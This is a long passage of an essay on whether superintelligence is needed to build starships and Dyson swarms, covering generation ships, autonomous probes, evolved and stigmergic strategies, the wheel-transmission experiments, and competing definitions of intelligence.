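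Another concern is gravity, which a ship can imitate by spinning. Irons and Irons worry that friction with the air inside would slow the spin, so the ship would need constant power to maintain it. This seems mistaken, because there is almost no friction once the air turns with the hull, and forces inside a closed ship can't change its total spin.

Their concern about small ecosystems is more serious. Isolated areas lose species, and each loss makes further ones more likely. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona covering a little over a hectare, and the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. Nobody has kept people alive in a closed ecosystem for even one generation, and Chrysalis would need about fifteen. The limit could be biology itself, and a superintelligence that wanted to send living people would face it too.

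If crewed ships did work, their slowness would hardly matter on the scale of the Galaxy. Suppose each colony starts with 1,500 people, grows by 1% a year until it has a billion, and then sends a ship to a star as far away as Proxima Centauri is from the Sun. Each step takes about 1,740 years, and crossing the Galaxy takes about 41 million years. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a similar range for slow ships, from 50 million to a billion years.

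This assumes that expansion continues, but it dies out if each colony founds fewer than one successful colony on average. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes related models in which colonists leave large parts of the Galaxy empty, or collapse if they expand too fast. It suggests that industry run by autonomous AI could make slow expansion worthwhile even where biological colonisation isn't. That would give AI an advantage in cost and motive but wouldn't make biological colonisation impossible.

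### What a probe must decide alone

A radio signal takes about three seconds to reach the Moon and return, but a crew or a machine at Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for an answer from Earth. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes four kinds of probe, which differ in how much they must decide by themselves.

| Probe | What it has to do alone | Could a crew do it? |
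|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Follow a planned programme, correct its course and deal with faults | Yes, but at enormous extra cost |
| Philosopher | Plan its own research, test its own hypotheses and perhaps copy itself | Yes for the research; copying also needs an industry |
| Founder | Build a habitat, perhaps alter a planet, and perhaps raise the first colonists | Yes for raising children; the building would need many machines |
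| Ambassador | Communicate safely with an alien civilisation | Perhaps, but with no guarantee of safety |

To compare these tasks, Hein and Baxter use a measure of intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight given to an environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight given to a goal g in that environment, and V(μ, g) is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal there. An agent scores highly by doing well at many goals in many environments. Hein and Baxter assume that an Explorer trained on our own solar system would score close to zero somewhere completely unfamiliar. This assumption applies to a program that can't learn on the way, and better AI could avoid the problem.

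They think the main difficulty for a replicating probe's AI is adapting the design to whatever the new system contains. Asteroids, comets and moons differ in composition, so each may need different mining and manufacturing methods. Heating loose rock until the grains stick together works on many kinds of material but may produce weaker parts. Each pure metal or special alloy needs its own process. Freitas gave no details of the AI that his 500-tonne replicator would need.

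People are good at this kind of improvisation. They would also be good at raising children, which is the Founder's strangest task because it would have to start from frozen embryos or stored genetic data, with no adult humans present. A machine would have to supply food, teaching and the microbes that people normally pick up from one another. Hein and Baxter report the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that infants left without adults would develop abnormally and die out. A crew of couples would avoid this problem by having children and raising them themselves.

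The drawback of sending people is the mass they require. Hein estimated that an AI would have to weigh less than about 100 tonnes to be lighter than the human it replaced. He also estimated that by about 2050 a payload with the computing power of one brain would weigh 260 tonnes: 40 for the computer, 100 for solar cells, 100 for radiators and 20 for everything else. By those figures, one artificial brain weighs as much as two or three passengers, but it is about 6,000 times lighter than Chrysalis's mass per passenger. The 2050 estimate assumes that chips keep improving at their past rate and that the AI needs as much computing power as a brain, which it may not.

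A living brain without a body might control a probe using far less power than a computer. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, while Hein estimated that a computer matching it would need between a million and 100 billion watts. Armstrong and Sandberg would accept modified animal brains in place of computers, but they don't describe a probe controlled by one. Such a brain would need food, oxygen and protection from radiation for the whole flight, and nobody knows how to shut one down for centuries and revive it. Growing the brain from frozen cells on arrival would avoid having to keep it alive during the flight, but another controller would have to fly the probe until the brain had grown and learned its job.

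A crew would also lack the support from Earth that Apollo had. Apollo's three-person crews had 400,000 people supporting them. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, engineers on the ground worked out how to adapt the air filters and restart the command module. On a ship of 1,500 people, perhaps 750 would be working adults, and they would have to maintain every machine on board and replace the ones that wore out, including the computers. A library could preserve the instructions, but practical skills also need teachers and regular use. The ship would need either a much larger population or machines that could do most of the work. Using such machines would bring back the automation that the crew was supposed to replace, though people could help when something unexpected happened.

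### With and without computers

Biological minds without computers would probably fail. They could design a great deal by hand, given centuries, and a ship between stars has years to correct its course. But a fusion engine needs control within thousandths of a second, and a dense swarm requires tracking hundreds of neighbours around each collector. Simple feedback devices might handle some of this, so exceptions are possible. These feats probably require computation in the narrow sense, though only in modest amounts.

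With ordinary computers, biological minds could probably build a swarm and send slow probes past nearby stars, as long as their civilisation survived for thousands of years and kept working on the problem. Nobody has yet built the self-copying factory, but it looks like a very large set of engineering problems that people could divide among themselves. Crewed travel is less certain because the crew would need a closed ecosystem. An uncrewed replicator might need a controller about as adaptable as a person. If ordinary software can't provide that, it would require human-level AI, but not superintelligence. Superintelligence is therefore probably not necessary for these feats.

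Enhanced biological minds should be able to do at least as much. The most useful enhancement might be longer life rather than greater intelligence. People who lived for a thousand years could board a ship like Chrysalis and get off at the other end, without having to pass every skill down through fifteen generations. Hein and Baxter also discuss changing human bodies to suit a new planet, which might cost less than changing the planet. But Bostrom's definitions allow a superintelligence to be made of living tissue, so people who enhanced their brains enough would be superintelligent themselves, and their starships would be no evidence against the necessity claim.

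## Whether strategies nobody computed could suffice

The most radical alternative to superintelligence is an uncomputed strategy, which, unlike ordinary engineering, works without anyone having planned it. Four kinds might matter for starships and megastructures: passive physics, evolved design, coordination through traces left in the environment, and practices that people inherit without understanding them.

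### Drifting between the stars

In July 2025 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, a comet from another star and the third interstellar object found so far. Nobody built or launched it, yet far from the Sun it moves at about 58 kilometres a second, more than three times as fast as Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft now leaving the solar system. At that speed it would cover the distance to Proxima Centauri in about 22,000 years.

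So an object can cross between stars without any computation, but reaching one takes either aim or an enormous number of objects. The Sun's neighbourhood has about one star for every ten cubic parsecs. An object drifting through it at 58 kilometres a second would pass within the Earth-Sun distance of a star about once in 10¹⁵ years, roughly 100,000 times the age of the universe. Astronomers see such objects only because space contains so many of them. Aiming avoids those misses, and people could do the necessary calculation by hand.

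A comet also can't stop, observe anything or report home, but a natural object like it could carry life. Lithopanspermia is the idea that an impact can knock rocks with living microbes inside off one planet, and that the rocks can carry them to another. Pieces of Mars have landed on Earth, and the inside of at least one stayed below 40 °C on the way. A microbe that arrived somewhere wet and multiplied would be close to a replicating probe.

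Rocks are much less likely to travel between planets of different stars than between planets of the same star. In 2003 the planetary scientist Jay Melosh calculated that probably no rock from the Sun's rocky planets had ever landed on a rocky planet of another star. Edward Belbruno and colleagues found much better odds in 2012 for the cluster in which the Sun formed, where stars were close together and moved slowly past one another. But such clusters usually break up within a few hundred million years, so life would have had to start very early to spread this way.

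### Reefs, acorns and cells

Evolution has produced very large structures. Coral polyps are mostly a few millimetres wide, yet they built the Great Barrier Reef, which is about 2,300 kilometres long. The world's reefs grow by roughly a billion tonnes of limestone a year. At that rate, corals would take about 330 million years to deposit as much material as the thinnest iron film that could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. The Sun has existed for more than ten times that long, but corals couldn't build in space because they need warm, shallow seawater.

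Evolved designs also collect a great deal of energy. Plants, algae and bacteria store sunlight at a rate of about 130 trillion watts, over seven times the power humanity used in 2015. That puts them at 0.81 on the Kardashev scale. Armstrong and Sandberg's acorn grows into one of these collectors without supervision.

Self-copying is the ability engineers most need and don't have. Cooper (2013), in *Robotic Replicators*, lists four parts that every self-copying machine requires and points out that living cells have all of them.

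| Part | In a cell | In Cooper's proposed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Program | DNA and RNA | Digital blueprints |
| Duplicator | Enzymes that copy the program | The part of a 3D printer that lays down layers |
| Controller | Molecules that switch genes off | A computer |
| Factory | Ribosomes, which make proteins | The whole printer, with mining and smelting equipment |

Cooper expected humanity to have such probes within two or three decades. That looks optimistic, because a printer that works in layers a tenth of a millimetre thick can't make a computer chip, whose parts are thousands of times smaller. Centauri Dreams notes that even the simplest bacterium can grow, which today's machines can't.

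A bacterium copies itself with a genome of about a megabyte, so self-copying needs no intelligence. But a bacterium relies on the water around it to bring it ingredients, and a probe on an asteroid would not have that water.

### Building by leaving traces

Termites build mounds several metres high without an architect or a plan. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for the way they coordinate. A worker drops a pellet of soil, which changes what the next worker does there. A small heap attracts more pellets and becomes a pillar. Grassé's followers thought that workers responded mainly to scent in the soil, but more recent experiments suggest that moisture and the curve of the surface matter too. Strangers coordinate through prices in a loosely similar way.

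This method works on a very large scale. In north-eastern Brazil, one species of termite has made about 200 million mounds, each around 2.5 metres tall, over an area the size of Great Britain. They contain some ten cubic kilometres of soil, and some are nearly 4,000 years old. The mounds are heaps of waste from tunnelling, though, not parts of one huge structure.

Machines can coordinate in the same way. In 2014 engineers at Harvard showed that small robots could build a chosen structure out of blocks, with each robot responding only to the blocks around it, but a computer had first worked out the rules that would lead to that structure. Termites inherited their rules from ancestors whose mounds had worked. Rules for building a Dyson swarm couldn't be inherited this way, because no ancestor has built one.

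Stigmergy might help robots spread solar panels across Mercury, because a mark left on the ground stays in place. In orbit, a mark can drift away from the collectors near it. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a marker one kilometre farther out than a collector falls more than nine kilometres behind it on every circuit. Mistakes in orbit are also more dangerous, since a badly placed collector could start a collisional cascade, while a badly placed pellet spoils only a little of a termite mound. Collectors in a dense swarm would need to predict their neighbours' positions, and traces record only past positions.

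### The wheel experiment

People often use techniques that nobody fully understands. For example, the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, make excellent bows, but interviews showed that their bow-makers understood only some of the mechanical trade-offs. If technology can improve without understanding, a society might in principle develop a starship the same way.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the underlying idea in Lille in 2019. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. The students worked in 14 chains of five, with five tries each. Everyone except the first student in each chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced.

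The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. On a ten-question test that asked which of two wheels would be faster, the first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and speeds rose about as much as before. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies, but most of the theories covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

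Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a critic, Morin, who objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that "learners do not tinker at random". Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, granted that intelligence plays some role but thought the evidence favoured culture on balance.

A group in Lyon found that the test was flawed because each question offered a third answer, "no difference", that was never correct (*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*). Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have lost about a third of their marks. When the group repeated the experiment with a new test that left this answer out, understanding rose along with speed.

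Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels again got faster. Speed had no clear relation to scores on the test of paired wheels, but it was clearly related to the quality of participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations. The researchers concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

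So people in these chains probably did learn something about the wheel. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested whether that learning was necessary, using 900 participants. Some adjusted a simulated wheel, and others moved four unlabelled sliders that followed the same hidden rules. For a final group, the experimenters randomly shuffled the rewards among the settings, so there was nothing to understand.

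Rewards rose over the generations even in the shuffled version, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum was 40 pence per try. People kept lucky settings and dropped unlucky ones. Those who had a real pattern to exploit earned about 11 pence more per try, partly because people preferred symmetrical settings, which suit the wheel. In a second experiment without this advantage, the difference was about 4 pence. Knowing that the task involved a wheel made no difference to earnings.

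I find this good evidence that people can improve a technology without understanding it, though understanding helps. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work, also concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough.

But everyone in these experiments started with a working design and tried to improve it. Saral and colleagues point out that inventing something new may demand more reasoning. In their second experiment, progress also slowed when the best settings lay among many that failed completely. A starship project would begin in that situation. A chain's 25 tries would take 250 years if each were a ten-year test flight. A patient society could wait that long, but if all 25 probes went silent, nobody would know which design to copy. Inherited practice is more promising for keeping a ship running. A crew could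 follow its ancestors' maintenance routines without knowing why they worked, until something broke that the routines didn't cover.

### Radio and spaceflight as instincts

Perhaps natural selection could produce advanced technology directly. In a 1987 talk, published in 1992, the palaeontologist David Raup speculated that animals on other planets might have evolved to communicate by radio, just as animals on Earth evolved calls and colours. Their signals might persist much longer than those of a civilisation, whose habits change quickly. Astronomers who detected such a signal could be hearing animals that had never built anything.

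Raup's argument that animals could evolve radio is plausible in general but weak for signals we could detect from another star. Several groups of fish have independently evolved something fairly close to radio, organs that produce electric fields for navigating and signalling to one another. Weak fields are useful at short range, so selection could favour these organs at every stage of their evolution. A sensitive radio search can detect a narrow signal of about 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre. To produce that at Earth, a transmitter at Proxima Centauri sending in all directions would need about two billion watts. An animal signalling to a mate a few kilometres away would gain nothing from that much power.

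The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder applied similar reasoning to spaceflight in his novel *Permanence* (2002), in which a character argues that consciousness evolves to deal with unforeseen situations and that whatever a species masters becomes instinctive. Just as people throw stones without thinking about ballistics, a species might one day maintain its machines without thinking at all.

Ćirković, in an essay also called *Permanence*, develops the idea to explain why we see no aliens. Intelligence is an adaptation like any other, so it lasts only while it helps its owners to reproduce. Schroeder compares people who settle in a swamp with the crocodiles already there. The crocodiles only have to swim and eat, while the people depend on pumps and a functioning society, both of which will fail at some point over millions of years. On each colonised world, descendants who fit the environment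 without tools would eventually replace the toolmakers. The species would survive its loss of intelligence but could no longer build starships.

The hypothesis contains two different forecasts. In one, the descendants become something like crocodiles and stop travelling. That would explain why we see no other civilizations, but it would not be a case of interstellar travel by a strategy nobody computed. In the other, the descendants keep using their ships by instinct, which would be such a case.

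An instinct for launching ships would be hard to keep. Selection maintains an ability only if individuals who lose it leave fewer descendants, and a colony that launches one ship every 1,740 years, as in the earlier example of slow colonisation, would go about 70 human generations without using the skill. Cave fish lost their eyes because they had no use for them. Selection between colonies might compensate, since colonies that kept launching ships would found more colonies. Even so, an instinct is rather like a look-up table of solutions to past problems, and each new planetary system would present problems that aren't in it.

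Ćirković doesn't endorse the hypothesis. He objects that a civilisation could build many layers of safeguards against losing its intelligence and add new ones as old ones failed. He also thinks the hypothesis neglects mass extinctions, in which luck matters more than fitness. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) makes the broader criticism that biologists too readily assume every evolutionary change is an adaptation.

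### The missing steps

The main objection to an evolved starship is that natural selection can't plan ahead. As the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum explains in Nautilus' *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, it works through small changes to what already exists, without foresight. An eye can evolve because a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful, a cup-shaped patch is more useful, and a lens improves it further. Nobody knows of a similar series of useful steps from a planet's surface to interstellar flight.

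Escaping Earth takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres a second. A diving peregrine falcon reaches about 0.1. An animal that reached five would fall back and die, so its descendants couldn't build on the achievement.

The closest thing to a rocket in nature may be the bombardier beetle, which mixes chemicals in its abdomen and fires a boiling spray at attackers at around 10 metres a second. By the ordinary rocket equation, reaching escape speed with that exhaust would take a mass ratio of

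m₀/m₁ = exp(11,200 / 10) = exp(1,120) ≈ 10⁴⁸⁶

A better spray would help a beetle survive, but only until the spray was good enough to drive off the attacker. Natural selection would not then favour an exhaust hundreds of times faster.

One possible reply is that life could spread in much smaller steps, from comet to comet. A comet two kilometres in radius has an escape speed of about one metre a second, and a froghopper, an insect a few millimetres long, jumps faster than that. Freeman Dyson imagined genetically engineered trees that would grow on comets and spread from one to another. The Sun's outer cloud may contain a trillion comets, and other stars occasionally pass through it, so life that could hop between comets might reach another star without making a long jump.

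By a rough estimate, the hopping could work. If a trillion such comets lay within 50,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and moved past one another at about 200 metres a second, a seed that drifted for a million years would have about a 1 in 22 trillion chance of hitting one. Releasing 22 trillion seeds would therefore produce about one hit on average. At a milligram each, they would weigh 22,000 tonnes, only about a millionth of a comet's mass.

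Comets greatly reduce the gap in speed, but living on them would be difficult. At 10,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a one-square-kilometre leaf would receive about 14 watts of sunlight. The ice is about ten degrees above absolute zero, and any seed would have to survive a million years of radiation. Dyson also relies on engineers to create his trees. Without engineers, some organism would have to reach the comets and survive there before selection could adapt it to them.

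### Machines that outlive their makers

Self-copying machines are a better reply, because their makers could take the difficult first steps. Cooper describes probes without AI as simple automatons that would follow their programming from asteroid to asteroid until somebody directed them to the stars. The probes might then carry on even if their makers died out. Once machines are travelling between stars, natural selection can act on them, since those that leave more copies become more common.

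Such a line of machines lasts only if it copies its program accurately enough. Suppose each probe makes k copies, the program has L bits, and each bit has a chance u of coming out wrong. If any error ruins a copy, the line survives only when

k × (1 − u)ᴸ > 1

For two copies and a program of a trillion bits, the error rate must stay below about one in 1.4 trillion. Known error-correction methods can do better. But a line of probes that copies itself perfectly can't adapt, and the next system may have the wrong kind of asteroids. Allowing some harmless errors would give selection variation to act on, but more probes would fail.

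Kershenbaum thinks intelligent probes would vary their offspring on purpose, making one for swimming and another for flying, and would still end up competing with one another. Choosing those variations would again involve planning. Probes that changed only by accident would travel between stars by a strategy that nobody was still computing, although engineers would have produced the original design.

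### Evolution as a search

Defenders of the necessity claim can also object that evolution is itself an enormous search, and so a computation in the broad sense. On this view, the acorn fits the rule that great feats need a great deal of computation, because evolution did the computing over billions of years.

We can estimate the size of the search. Microbes make up nearly all the organisms that have ever lived, and they produce about 2 × 10³⁰ new cells a year. Over four billion years, that comes to roughly 10⁴⁰ cells. A typical bacterium has about four million letters of DNA, each worth two bits, so the total amount of copying is

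10⁴⁰ × 8 × 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁴⁶ bits

At the Landauer limit and room temperature, erasing that many bits would take about 400,000 years of humanity's energy use at the 2015 rate, or less than a second of the Sun's full output. This counts only the copying. A computer would also have to simulate the environment, including the oceans and predators, that determined which variants survived. Bostrom estimates that re-running the evolution of nervous systems would take between about 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ operations in total, a range that includes the number of erasures counted here.

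Evolution's search was too small to succeed by brute force. Trying 10⁴⁰ possibilities covers every combination of only 133 yes-or-no decisions. Bacteria miscopy about one letter of DNA in two billion. At that rate, a feature that needed four particular errors in the same round of copying would probably have appeared a few times in the history of life, and one that needed five would almost certainly never have appeared. Evolution can cross somewhat wider gaps because harmless changes can build up one at a time and old organs can take on new uses. Still, it has depended much more on useful intermediate steps than on the number of attempts, so calling evolution a computation doesn't make an evolved starship more likely.

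The objection succeeds for evolved designs if evolution counts as computation. But then human engineers have the same vast computation behind them, because their brains evolved, and the necessity claim no longer distinguishes a superintelligence from an oak tree. The objection also doesn't cover the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, which no search produced.

### What each kind could reach

| Strategy | Within reach | Out of reach |
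|---|---|---|
| Passive physics | Unaimed drifting between stars, perhaps with microbes aboard | Choosing a target, reporting home, building a swarm |
| Evolved design | Self-copying in water, collecting sunlight across a planet, possibly spreading among comets | Taking off from an Earth-sized planet, building a swarm |
| Traces in the surroundings | Huge structures on solid ground | Keeping a dense swarm from colliding |
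| Inherited practice | Improving and maintaining machines that already work | Probably the first working starship or self-copying factory |

Combining the strategies fills some of these gaps. Microbes can ride on rocks thrown into space by impacts, and people can maintain by habit what their ancestors designed. But no known combination can get something off an Earth-sized planet and steer it to a chosen star, or build a Dyson swarm, unless somebody has worked out at least the first design.

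## What the answers imply about intelligence

A line of probes that spread between stars without thinking would show that starflight doesn't require intelligence, unless the spreading itself counts as a form of intelligence. The claim that superintelligence is sufficient for starflight also depends on how we define intelligence. If intelligence means success at reaching goals, a superintelligence succeeds at nearly every goal, and reaching another star is a goal. "Superintelligence reaches the stars" is then nearly true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about rockets, interstellar dust or factories.

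Because of this circularity, no evidence could count against the claim. Suppose astronomers found a species that could prove in seconds theorems that had defeated humans for centuries, but that had failed to leave its planet after trying for ten thousand years. Anyone who defines intelligence by success could reply that the species wasn't superintelligent.

Judging intelligence by results also gives strange rankings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the standard were survival or number of offspring. They also describe a game in which an intelligent player can do worse than an unintelligent one. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player would keep saying yes, but the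 questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by "dumb luck". Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows. By that standard, a civilisation could plan a mission intelligently and still lose every probe to unmeasured dust.

### Success across many environments

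Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

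One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, always guessing one head is right half the time, and no other strategy does better. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, always guessing one head is right only 18% of the time, while a player who notices the bias and switches to two heads is right 81% of the time. An agent must adapt in this way to score well across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

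This measure largely avoids the circularity because no single complicated feat affects the total score much. If describing an asteroid mine takes 1,000 bits more than describing the coin game, the mine has about 10³⁰¹ times less weight, so an agent could fail at the mine completely and lose almost none of its score. An agent could therefore score very high without being able to build a starship, and building one wouldn't by itself give it a high score.

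The weighting is also the part of the formula most open to dispute. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A different weighting could rank the same agents differently. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

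### Efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. In his view, skill is only the output of intelligence. A programmer can give a system any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

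Chollet measures how far a task differs from practice by its generalisation difficulty:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that performs well enough in the new situations, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the extra information needed to produce S from T. Suppose a good mining program for a distant planetary system needs a million bits, and a program perfected on our own asteroids supplies all but 200,000 of them. The generalisation difficulty, H(S | T) / H(S), is 0.2. If the old program already works, the difficulty is zero, and success in the new system is no evidence of the miner's ability to adapt.

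For Chollet, two civilisations with identical fleets can differ greatly in intelligence. If both started with the same knowledge, and one learned from five failed probes what the other learned from fifty, the first is more intelligent. A civilisation that built its fleet from another's finished blueprints would have shown very little intelligence.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds and compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but can't survive on Venus or in interstellar space, and the human mind is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet also says individuals are bad at planning more than a few years ahead, though groups can do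 better.

The main doubt about Chollet's definition is that it may be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's tests may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle.

### The size of a system's goals

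The biologist Michael Levin compares minds by the scale of what they try to achieve. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, he defines a system's cognitive light cone as the region of space and time in which it can take measurements and try to change things. A tick's cone is small and brief, whereas a person can work towards goals on another continent or beyond their own lifetime.

A system can reach a distant place without trying to affect anything there. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes the states a system can physically reach from the goals it cares about. Voyager 1 is far beyond the planets, but its control systems have much smaller goals, such as keeping its antenna pointed at Earth and its instruments running.

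Levin allows very simple systems to have goals. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* treats a thermostat as roughly the simplest case, because it works to bring about a certain state and corrects for disturbances. Besides the size of a system's goals, *Mind Everywhere* considers the range of options open to the system and its competence in choosing among them, so a foolish emperor wouldn't be intelligent just for wanting to rule the Galaxy.

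### Whole planets and whole economies

Groups can be intelligent as well as individuals, and *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) extends this observation to planets. It defines planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that inhabitants acquire and apply on a planetary scale, in a way that becomes part of how the planet works. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that the three describe the idea as a thought experiment. In an essay for OpenMind, Walker suggested that intelligent individuals may be a passing phase on the way to a collective intelligence that can act intentionally across the globe. By that standard, humanity's warming of the climate is planetary in scale but not yet intelligent, since nobody intended it.

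The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that "intelligence" often refers to two different abilities, the thinking ability of a single mind and the ability to achieve goals, which belongs mostly to large systems of people and tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's people and computers design chips, which go into better computers for designing the next generation. No person could do this alone, and Vinding adds that Intel couldn't do it without the rest of the world economy. So he thinks the real question behind whether intelligence could grow explosively is whether the economy could.

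### Four test cases

Four imaginary cases show how much depends on the choice of account:

- An unthinking replicator copies itself from star to star by following a fixed program.
- A brilliant species lives on an ocean world and cannot smelt metal.
- A civilisation of human-level minds reaches the stars after a million years of work.
- A superintelligence runs on a computer but controls no machinery.

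| Account | Unthinking replicator | Ocean species | Patient civilisation | Superintelligence without machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success across environments | Very low | High | Human level for each member | Very high |
| Chollet: efficient learning | Close to zero | High | Human level for each member | Very high |
| Levin: size of goals | Small | Possibly large | Very large, if it kept the goal throughout | Small until it can act |
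| Frank and colleagues: planetary knowledge | None | High, if it manages its ocean together | High | None by itself |
| Vinding: one mind's thinking | None | High | Human level | Very high |
| Vinding: a whole system's success | High, if spreading is a goal | Low for anything that needs metal | Very high | Low |

The replicator gets its one high rating only if spreading counts as a goal, and in that case bacteria also rate very highly. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the replicator resembles Deep Blue, because it does very well in one complicated environment and poorly nearly everywhere else. On Chollet's measure, it gets little credit for skill its designers built in. On Levin's account, the line of probes may cover thousands of light years, but no part of it has a goal on that scale, since each probe only tries to find metal, make parts and launch copies.

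For the ocean species, the accounts differ over whether a mind's circumstances are part of its intelligence. Hot springs on Earth's seabed reach about 400 °C, which would melt tin but not copper or iron, and nobody can light a fire under water. In Legg and Hutter's formal model, an agent only receives and sends signals, so its body and its ocean are part of the environment, and the same mind gets the same score wherever it lives. Chollet's definition would also rate the species highly, but his tests might not, because they assume the knowledge that humans are born with. People navigate much better in two dimensions than in three, while animals that spend their lives swimming might not.

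The patient civilisation raises the question of whose intelligence we are measuring. Each member is ordinary, but together they do something no member could do alone or perhaps even fully understand. Even if we treat the civilisation as a single agent, it might look slow on Chollet's measure. It would have needed ten thousand times as much experience as a rival that took a century, assuming both started with the same knowledge and gained experience at the same rate. On Levin's account, the answer depends on what the members wanted. The civilisation had a goal a million years long if every generation meant to reach the stars, but if each generation only wanted slightly better ships for local trade, the large result came from many small goals.

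The superintelligence without machinery ranks at the top on some accounts of intelligence and near the bottom on others. It could still design a starship, and if people were willing to build it, the superintelligence could achieve far more without any change in how it thinks. This case doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which is about a superintelligent civilisation with its own economy. But anyone who infers "it can build anything" from "it thinks better than anyone" has switched from one account of intelligence to another.

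The circularity disappears if "superintelligent" refers to the ability to think or learn, and the starship is evidence of how well the whole system succeeds. The sufficiency claim then predicts that a high ability to think or learn leads to a high level of success for the whole system, and this prediction could be wrong.

### A machine that only looks things up

All of these accounts except Vinding's first sense of intelligence depend at least partly on what a system does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. His target was the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

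In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. Each time the judge in a Turing test types something, a machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next sentence. The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". A witty reply would show only that some programmer had been witty. The argument also applies to robots. Senses with limited precision can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so a table listing a response to each sequence of inputs could in principle control a replicating probe.

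Block thinks a machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, as children do, rather than merely displaying its makers' intelligence. Block calls the table unintelligent because it does so little with its information, and would still call it that if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its internal workings.

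Legg and Hutter would call a gigantic lookup table intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. Block finds that conclusion absurd. By Chollet's definition, the table has no intelligence because it starts with every answer and learns nothing.

### How big the table would have to be

Such a table grows extremely fast. Suppose a probe makes one observation at each of 400 steps, and each observation has two possible results, such as "metal here" or "no metal here". The right action may depend on everything the probe has seen, so the table needs a separate entry for each possible history. For the last step alone, that is

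2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ entries

The visible universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries for every atom. It would cover less than seven minutes of a probe's flight if the probe made one observation a second. A probe that made one observation a day on a 42-year flight to Proxima Centauri would need about 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ entries.

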